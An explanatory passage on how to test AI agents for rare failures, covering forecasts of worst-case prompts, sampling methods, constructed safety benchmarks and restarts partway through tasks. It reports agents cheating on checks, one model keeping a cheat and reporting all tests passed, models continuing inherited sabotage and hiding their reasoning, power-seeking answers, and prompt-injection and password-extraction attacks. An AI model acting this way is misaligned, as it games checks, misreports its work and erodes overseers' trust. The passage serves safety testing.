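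The statistical bound remains correct in such cases, but it can allow many failures. After 1,000 random starts without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.3%, which allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a more extreme example: a chat model that will probably answer a request it should refuse, but only for one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred.

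### Forecasting the worst prompt

A test that records only passes and failures doesn't show how likely the model was to fail on each prompt. If the probability of harm is one in ten billion on one prompt and one in fifty on another, the model will probably pass a single run of each. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's response shows a given behaviour. This is V(s) with a cost of 1 for the behaviour.

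Their forecast rests on how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of prompts grows. They convert each probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and pair each with its rarity. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score stands for a prompt of the kind that turns up about once in 1,000, and the tenth highest for one that turns up about once in 100. Finally, they fit a straight line to the score against the logarithm of the rarity and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and for one of them, the Gumbel shape, this plot is linear.

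On this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the worst prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the worst in a thousand has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast exponent for the worst prompt in 10,000 is then about 2.7, a probability of 0.2%. For 100,000 prompts, the forecast probability is 1.7%.

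Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using queries written by a language model. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the tested model would write one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling responses. For four models, they used 100, 500 or 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

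The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Many of these probabilities were so small that a large relative error made little practical difference. But someone who relies on a single forecast cannot know in advance whether it is one of the inaccurate ones.

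In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that cast Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 0.5, which is when a developer would need a forecast.

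Harm can also add up when no single prompt is especially dangerous. If every prompt has a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm, a million uses will produce about ten failures. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the probability of at least one failure across all uses. With 1,000 test queries, the average error of these forecasts was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from one distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of prompts. They suggest drawing test prompts from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that people may use models in new ways.

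### When the forecast is too low

Drawing test prompts from the same distribution as deployment prompts is not enough if the test happens to lack a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In a case they chose to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

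They split the forecast's error into parts. One is random noise, which has the same form for every model and usually pushes the forecast up. Another comes from the shape of the model's scores, because a straight line falls below the true curve if that curve bends upwards. A third arises when later use contains a risky kind of prompt that the test lacks, so the line describes only the ordinary prompts. If a model's scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only ordinary prompts can succeed. The robot's Yard example has the same problem, except that here the tester could have found the missing starts with a large enough sample.

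Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model. They repeatedly split a large pool of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the worst scores in the deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. Done naively, this training can make failures more predictable by making them more common. In one trial, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks any part of a training update that would directly raise a prompt's risk score.

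The main language-model experiment was a game in which the model must not reveal a password in its system prompt. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts contained none about 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 contained at least one about 94% of the time. Training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords not used in training, whereas training the model simply to be safer cut it less than sixfold. On the toxic user prompts, a gentler version of the training that changes the model as little as possible cut the error 3.2-fold.

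These gains apply to new sets of prompts of the kinds used in training. The method also worked when the test prompts came only from the mildest kind of attack and the later prompts came from the other kinds, but it needed samples of those other attacks. A developer who has no examples of a particular kind of starting prompt can't train the model to be predictable on it.

### How likely harm is from one prompt

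The forecasts need each test prompt's harm probability, which can take thousands of runs to measure for a well-trained model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five small and medium-sized models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They ran each request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times with random sampling.

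| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is not a failure rate, because a request with a harm probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted in it. The column is also sensitive to mistakes by the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, 63% of requests would be counted even if the model never failed. Still, two models with the same greedy score can differ a lot in how many requests carry some risk.

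Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate these small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They make the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations, then sample responses from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, suppose 250 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 5,000 times less likely to write each one. The estimate is 250/500 divided by 5,000, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably give no harmful response. The method requires access to the model's weights.

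Prompts that mean the same thing can have very different V(s), so a tester can't certify a prompt by testing a paraphrase of it, however precisely. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to evade the safety training. Rewording often shifted the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated harm probability was about one in eight million for a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 28% for the worst of that question's 25 rewordings.

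Estimates of harm probability for individual prompts can still be combined to describe a distribution of prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n prompts drawn independently from that distribution exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the rewordings and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. They appear to have split the rewordings individually at random. If so, nearly every original question had rewordings in both parts, and the result is stronger evidence about new wordings of the same questions than about new questions.

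### Searching the runs from one prompt

Sampling thousands of complete agent runs is slow because each run can include many tool calls. Lin and colleagues instead search the possible runs from one prompt. Their program builds a tree in which each branch is a different continuation, four tokens at a time, and sends completed tool calls to the environment to get their results. It explores many early branches first, then goes deeper along those that look most likely to end in harm. A run counts only if its probability is at least a chosen fraction, ε, of the probability of a typical run of the same length. The safety score is the total probability of the safe counted runs divided by the total probability of all counted runs.

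In a test on 72 prompts from an agent safety benchmark, the search found unsafe runs for prompts that models had passed with greedy decoding. Llama-3.1-70B had a mean score of 0.88 on the prompts that all four tested models had handled safely with greedy decoding. The search took two to six minutes per prompt on average.

The score can also show how a change in the starting state affects the agent. In seven scenarios where a tool's output contained hidden malicious instructions, a system prompt telling the agent to distrust such content raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.40 to 0.83. A more general safety reminder lowered it to 0.33. Removing the attack's phrase about ignoring previous instructions lowered it to 0.18, probably because safety training had taught the model to recognise that phrase.

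If the search covered every run above the floor and found no harm, it would prove that none of those runs is harmful from that one starting state, which sampling can't do. But harmful runs below the floor may be likely in total, even if each one is rare. Suppose a model refuses with the same sentence half the time and otherwise writes one of a million different harmful replies of similar length, each with a probability of one in two million. A typical run's probability, as Lin and colleagues define it, is about 0.25, so with ε = 0.001 the floor is 0.00025. Only the refusal is above it, so the safety score is 1 although the model fails half the time. The program samples endings for the branches it can't finish, which would catch some of these replies. It also stops after ten minutes per prompt, treats the environment's replies as fixed, and depends on a language model to judge which runs are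 unsafe.

### Sets that somebody constructed

Researchers deliberately wrote or selected the cases in most safety benchmarks. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 test cases for agents by combining kinds of harm, methods of attack and software environments drawn from the research literature. Each case has a goal that would count as a violation, a script that sets up the starting state (such as a mailbox containing an email with a password), and a program that checks afterwards whether the violation happened. The script recreates the same starting state every time, so testers can repeat runs and compare agents fairly.

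Attacks that used both the user's messages and the tools' output succeeded in 93.9% of cases on average, across four widely used agent systems. The researchers kept only combinations that made sense, discarded near-duplicates and adapted each attack as the agent responded. They did not select cases by how often they occur in the world. The average is therefore not the probability that an agent does harm in ordinary use, or even under a typical attack.

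Each confirmed violation in a fixed set proves that the agent is unsafe from a specific starting state, which refutes any claim that it is safe from every start. Running the same cases before and after a change shows whether the change helped on those cases. However, passing all 1,600 cases does not bound the agent's failure rate from other starts. The 299-run calculation requires random draws, in which every kind of start has its fair chance of appearing, and a hand-picked set leaves out any kind its designers forgot. The agent is then equally likely to pass whether the missing starts are safe or not, as with the two sites that differ only in the Yard.

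Two recent tests show how much a model's measured cheating rate can depend on the choice of scenarios. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often agents cheat, for example by passing an automatic check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases, behind four OpenAI models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for the same model on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. That is the lowest rate on the benchmark, and the next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheats 39% of the time. The two tests may define cheating differently as well as using different scenarios, so both figures could be right, but a cheating rate means little without the set of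 tasks behind it. A CheatBench researcher also told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating, so the rate also depends on the wording of the starting prompt.

### What a pooled rate hides

Gray Swan measured cheating rates across 25 scenarios, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, 0.8%. If the scenarios have equal weight, that rate could mean the model cheated 0.8% of the time in each one, or 20% of the time in one and never in the other 24. A rate of 4% could mean a model always cheated in one scenario and never in the others. A company whose work resembles one of the scenarios would want to know the rate for that scenario.

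Gray Swan warns that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, so a small rate adds up. If the 0.8% applied independently to every opportunity, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance would be over 98%. If the cheating were confined to one kind of task, users who never assign such tasks would see none of it.

The tracker also reports attacks hidden in the content that an agent reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, these attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The success rate over 15 attempts is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve than the rate for a single attempt. If each attack had the same, independent chance of success, 2.3% within 15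 attempts would mean about 0.15% per attack. If instead a few scenarios account for all the successes, an attacker who finds one of them will succeed far more often.

Repeated runs can show how failures are spread. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) used them to test models on ordinary questions, such as counting objects in a picture. The benchmark has 544 prompts, in 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants of the same question.

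Most of that drop follows from the single-try scores. Four independent answers that each have a 97% chance of being correct are all correct 89% of the time. If the errors had all fallen in the same 3% of families, 97% of families would have had four correct answers. Assuming the consistency score covers four answers per family, the measured 86% is close to the 89% expected from independent errors, so the errors were mostly scattered. The five best models also got at least one answer right in every family, so they resemble the model above that fails occasionally from many starts. Errors did cluster by type, though. Across the benchmark, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, which a single overall score would not show.

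These percentages don't estimate how often the models err in daily use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for how surprising a failure on them would be. In *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google asked the public to add everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

### A design that supports a clear claim

A tester who wants to bound the failure rate in use should draw starting states at random from records of use, including the system prompt and the state of any tools. Private data can make this difficult, and before release the only records may come from a small trial. For agents, the tester also has to rebuild the files and accounts as they were. Scripted starting states like those of Feng and colleagues make this possible. Whether to start runs partway through a task is a separate choice.

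A random sample may include too few cases from a small group to put a tight bound on that group's failure rate. Suppose an assistant handles 20 kinds of request, and the tester can do 11,940 runs. If the tester draws all the starting states at random and sees no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the average failure rate is at most 0.025%. But a kind of request that makes up one use in 1,000 will contribute only about 12 starts, and 12 passes show, with the same confidence, only that its failure rate is at most 22%. If the tester instead draws 597 starts from each kind and sees no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that all 20 failure rates are at most 1%.

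The second design gives a weaker bound on the average but a stronger one for each kind of request. The 1% bound also holds when the mix of requests changes, even if one kind becomes ten times as common, as long as the requests within each kind stay similar. If they change too, the density ratio κ determines how much looser the bound becomes.

The tester should rerun the starts that failed and report the worst groups along with the average. Chance alone will make one group look bad. If all 20 kinds of request have a true failure rate of 1% and the tester runs 100 starts from each, there is about an 80% chance that at least one group shows three or more failures. Testing new starts from the worst group will show whether its failure rate is really higher.

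The report should also state which distribution it covers. A reader can tell which bound to calculate, and when it stops applying, from a statement such as "No failures in 597 requests drawn at random from each of 20 kinds in October's records, one run each, with the standard system prompt and read-only access to files." That bound doesn't cover a new system prompt, write access to the files or an attacker searching for weak points. The report should separately list the starting states from which hand-picked attacks have made the policy fail.

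## What is learned by starting an AI agent in the middle of a task?

Starting an agent partway through a task shows how it behaves in situations that a test from a clean first prompt rarely or never produces. Several models that behave almost perfectly from a clean start do worse when they take over work that has already gone wrong, though how much worse depends on the model and the task.

### What a clean start leaves out

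A test that starts with a system prompt and a first request reaches later contexts only as often as the agent's own behaviour leads there. If an agent cheats very rarely, the test will probably contain no cheating, so the tester can't learn whether the agent, having cheated once, would admit it or continue. A cost limit at the first prompt hardly restricts behaviour in such a rare context.

In a long task, the agent may also be working from a summary of its earlier steps. The summary can omit an instruction or a warning, and a short test would miss the problem because it ends before any summary is made.

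In other cases the history comes from a different model. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes routers, programs that may pass a task that looks easy to a cheaper model. The new model inherits the earlier one's messages and files. It might almost never have produced them if it had worked from the first prompt, so its starting state resembles the robot's Yard.

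Researchers who trained agents to play video games met a similar problem. In 2015, Hado van Hasselt and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Atari agents from positions taken from a human expert's play, because an agent that always starts from the same position might memorise a sequence of moves. In 2018, Sam Witty and colleagues distinguished the states an agent reaches by its own play from states slightly off that path and states it could never reach. Their agents made poor decisions in states only slightly different from those they normally reached.

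### Taking over a drifting hedge fund

The most detailed experiment of this kind with language models uses a stock-trading simulation that Arike and colleagues built in 2025. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave an agent a hedge fund to run, with a system prompt telling it to maximise profit and ignore carbon emissions. Emails and news reports then pressed it to invest in greener companies. Goal drift is a gradual move away from the goal in the system prompt, and they measured it at each step as

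0.5 − 0.5 × (G − M)/T,

where G is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that serve the opposite goal, and T is the total budget. If all the money is invested, this is simply the share in the wrong stocks, so a fund with 20% in them scores 0.2. The measure looks only at current holdings. An agent that has drifted can therefore return to zero by selling.

Menon and colleagues ran each model with ten random seeds, which determined the stocks on offer and the messages. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, drifted, but drift in all the newer models stayed at or very near zero for 30 steps.

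The researchers then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it. Versions that reason at length before acting did better, but the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal without fully returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered, and GPT-5-mini struggled without one line in the system prompt, which said that the budget included money already invested.

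All ten runs per model continued the same history, so they estimate V(s) for a single starting state. Even if a model recovered in all ten runs, its true failure rate from that history could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The new model inherits the portfolio as well as the transcript, so if the fund is mostly in the wrong stocks, its drift score stays high until someone sells them, regardless of the new model's goal.

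The goal-switching test made this clearer. The system prompt told the agent to cut emissions until the fund fell below a threshold, then switch immediately to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the emissions phase and the next ten steps, and a newer model ran the last ten. When the emissions phase lasted 16 steps, only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently got back to zero. At 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others recognised the new goal and invested new money to match it, but did not sell the old green stocks. In one transcript, Qwen3 named two holdings as prime candidates for sale but kept them because nobody had ordered it to sell.

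In a goal-reversal test, each model built up its own history by pursuing profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the original system prompt to demand low emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably.

Menon and colleagues also ran a simpler test from a clean start, which did not predict these results. They put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in the next user message. Outside the GPT-5 family, Qwen3 was the best at following the system prompt, but it was among the worst at recovering from inherited drift. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, but they handled the goal reversal well.

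The effect was weaker in a second setting, where the agent orders the queue in a hospital emergency room. The system prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones regardless of their condition, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Drift was the number of patients wrongly placed ahead of others, divided by the maximum possible number. With five seeds per model, only Qwen3 still showed noticeable drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure. In the goal-switching version, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not fully recover. Menon and colleagues suspect the effect was weaker because sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio, but they did not test this.

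In the emergency room experiment, an agent that drifts from its instructions treats patients by medical need, which many people would consider the better behaviour. These experiments therefore measure whether an agent follows its instructions after a bad start, which matters for safety only when the instructions are safe.

### Does drift keep growing?

Drift in long conversations may level off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) followed three open models, Qwen2 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, through conversations of about eight to ten turns. The models rewrote text under increasingly contradictory instructions, or played customers of a shop or an airline. At each turn, the researchers measured how far a model's next-token probabilities differed from those of the reference model, GPT-4.1.

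Dongre and colleagues found that the difference D tended to return to a stable level instead of growing steadily. They fitted the change in D from one turn to the next as a + bD, with a negative b and a stable level of −a/b. For the smaller Llama model that level was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when the researchers restated the user's goal at turns four and seven. The tendency to return may be partly an artefact, because fitting a random walk of only about ten points can also give a negative b.

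If such a pull exists, the starting state should soon stop mattering. In Dongre and colleagues' model, the gap between D and its stable level shrinks by a constant factor each turn, apart from noise. With a factor of 0.5, less than 0.1% of the initial gap would remain after ten turns. GPT-5.1 behaved roughly like this when it took over the hedge fund, but Qwen3 drifted further. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they measure different quantities in different models. However, levelling off after a clean start does not imply recovery from a bad one, and the stable level may itself be unsafe.

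### Current models and inherited misconduct

Menon and colleagues ran their experiments between December 2025 and February 2026, mostly on models released in 2025. Wu and colleagues tested 18 newer models in November 2026. In their takeover tasks, a weaker model has already cheated on a coding test, endorsed misconduct or written a false record. The model that takes over passes if it checks the work, repairs it, tells the team and makes no false claims. They ran each task three times and scored each model only on the tasks it could solve alone.

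The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 81% of the takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. The table shows the takeover scores alongside scores for two other parts of the benchmark, in which a teammate pushes for an unsafe shortcut or asks the model to go along with a falsified result.

| Model | Resists unsafe pressure | Reports misconduct | Handles inherited misconduct |
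|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 100% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 95% | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 100% | 64% |

The five models' failure rates range from 2% to 36% in the last column, although the models would look almost equally safe from the first two columns alone.

Most of the failures were in coding tasks. The flagship models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those the cheat was still in the final code. Often the model noticed the cheat. In one task, an earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one input so that the code would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and let the faulty test fail. In a similar task where the earlier model had edited the test itself,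 Astra left the edit in place and Opus undid it.

Showing the new model a list of the changes made before the handover helped mainly with edited tests, which survived in 1 of 18 runs instead of 17. Code written to pass a particular test survived in 16 of 24 runs instead of 22.

A model that takes over a task must repair earlier harm to pass, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that it did further harm. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested whether models would continue the harm. Each of its 100 scenarios lists three harmful actions already taken, such as buying a leaked exam paper and studying from it, and offers two safe and two unsafe next steps. With a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose an unsafe step. When the prompt also told them to stay consistent with the strategy in the history, they chose an unsafe step 91% to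 98% of the time.

Neither the added sentence nor a history of unsafe actions was enough by itself. With the added sentence and a history of safe actions, no model exceeded 8%. A tester who tried the added sentence only with safe histories, and the unsafe histories only with a neutral prompt, would have passed all four models.

Other models chose unsafe steps with less prompting. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so 76% of the time under the neutral prompt, but 47% when Rodríguez Salgado rearranged the options. The smallest OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly avoided unsafe steps even with the added sentence. Each test was a single multiple-choice decision, with reasoning switched off where possible, and the model read a description of past actions instead of continuing its own session. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test closer to real use, in which an agent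 resumes an unsafe run with the single instruction "Continue" and has to stop before making a prohibited change.

### Tests by laboratories and a government institute

Developers and outside testers now sometimes test a model before release by starting it partway through a transcript. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK's AI Security Institute placed four Anthropic models in the role of research agents inside an AI company. None of them sabotaged the research when they started from the beginning. The institute then had a separate model write realistic attempts at sabotage, cut these off at various points and gave them to the tested models as their own earlier work. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 0%.

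When Mythos Preview continued a sabotage attempt whose history included reasoning about sabotage, its visible output misrepresented its private reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know the cause.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share weights, describes about 4,100 audit sessions per model. In each, an investigator model probes the tested model and may insert harmful earlier turns written as if the tested model had produced them. Some sessions with real tools continue actual work sessions from inside Anthropic, including ones where an agent had behaved recklessly. After these inserted turns, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely to behave badly than Claude Opus 5, but less likely than Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5.

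This weakness doesn't always improve along with the rest of a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but slightly worse on inserted turns. Anthropic also acknowledges that its audit has limited coverage of very long runs and only approximates work by several agents, because the investigator plays the other agents.

OpenAI starts from ordinary conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) pick user turns at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep each conversation up to that point and have the new model write the next reply. They use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method predicted the direction of the change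 84% of the time. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same was about as accurate overall, because many rates barely changed.

### Would the model ever write that history?

Critics can object that the model would never have produced the inserted history, so its behaviour there may have little to do with its behaviour in use. The model may also recognise from the unfamiliar text that it is being tested. Anthropic uses real sessions sparingly partly because one model's transcripts are unusual input for another. UK AISI found that all four models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked.

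Williams and colleagues measured part of this effect by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun and comparing the results with GPT-5.4's continuations of its own conversations. If everything else in the simulation had matched real use, the largest remaining forecast error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Their actual worst error was a factor of 21, for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, and it came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. This suggests that starting from another model's text adds relatively little error, but the test covered only successive models from one developer in ordinary chats, excluding file attachments and OpenAI's coding product.

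The goal-reversal test supports a different answer, because each model had written the history itself and some still ignored the new goal. That test is also unusual, since someone had changed the system prompt after the model wrote the history.

Deployed agents do receive work they didn't produce. Routers switch models, companies run several models in one workflow, and attackers can forge earlier turns. The risk then depends on how often such histories reach the new model, not on whether it would have written them itself. Suppose a model continues sabotage it inherits 7% of the time. If its own runs produce such a history once in a million sessions, it would continue sabotage in seven of every 100 million sessions. If another model's sabotage reaches it once in a thousand sessions, it would do so in seven of every 100,000, which is a thousand times as often.

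### What each starting point can certify

Running an agent from randomly drawn first prompts gives a bound on its average failure rate over whole tasks, but not on its failure rate from any particular later context. Generating replies from randomly drawn points in real conversations also gives a bound, but only on the next reply, and harm can accumulate over a long conversation.

To certify a model for handovers, a tester needs a random sample of real handovers, and the resulting bound covers only the mix of earlier models and tasks that the sample was drawn from. Wu and colleagues and UK AISI constructed their test cases instead of sampling them, so their rates can't be used to calculate such a bound.

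To study how an agent responds to its own mistakes, a tester can combine runs from first prompts with restarts from the middle of a task. Suppose the agent damages a file in 20 of 10,000 runs from first prompts. The tester restores each of those 20 situations and restarts the agent 50 times from each. If the agent hides the damage in 100 of the 1,000 restarts, the estimated chance that it both damages a file and hides the damage in a run from a first prompt is 0.2% × 10%, or 0.02%. The 10,000 runs alone would have contained only about two such cases, too few to measure the rate or see what triggers the hiding. The estimate depends on the 20 situations being typical, and it leaves out any kind of mistake that did not occur in the 10,000 runs.
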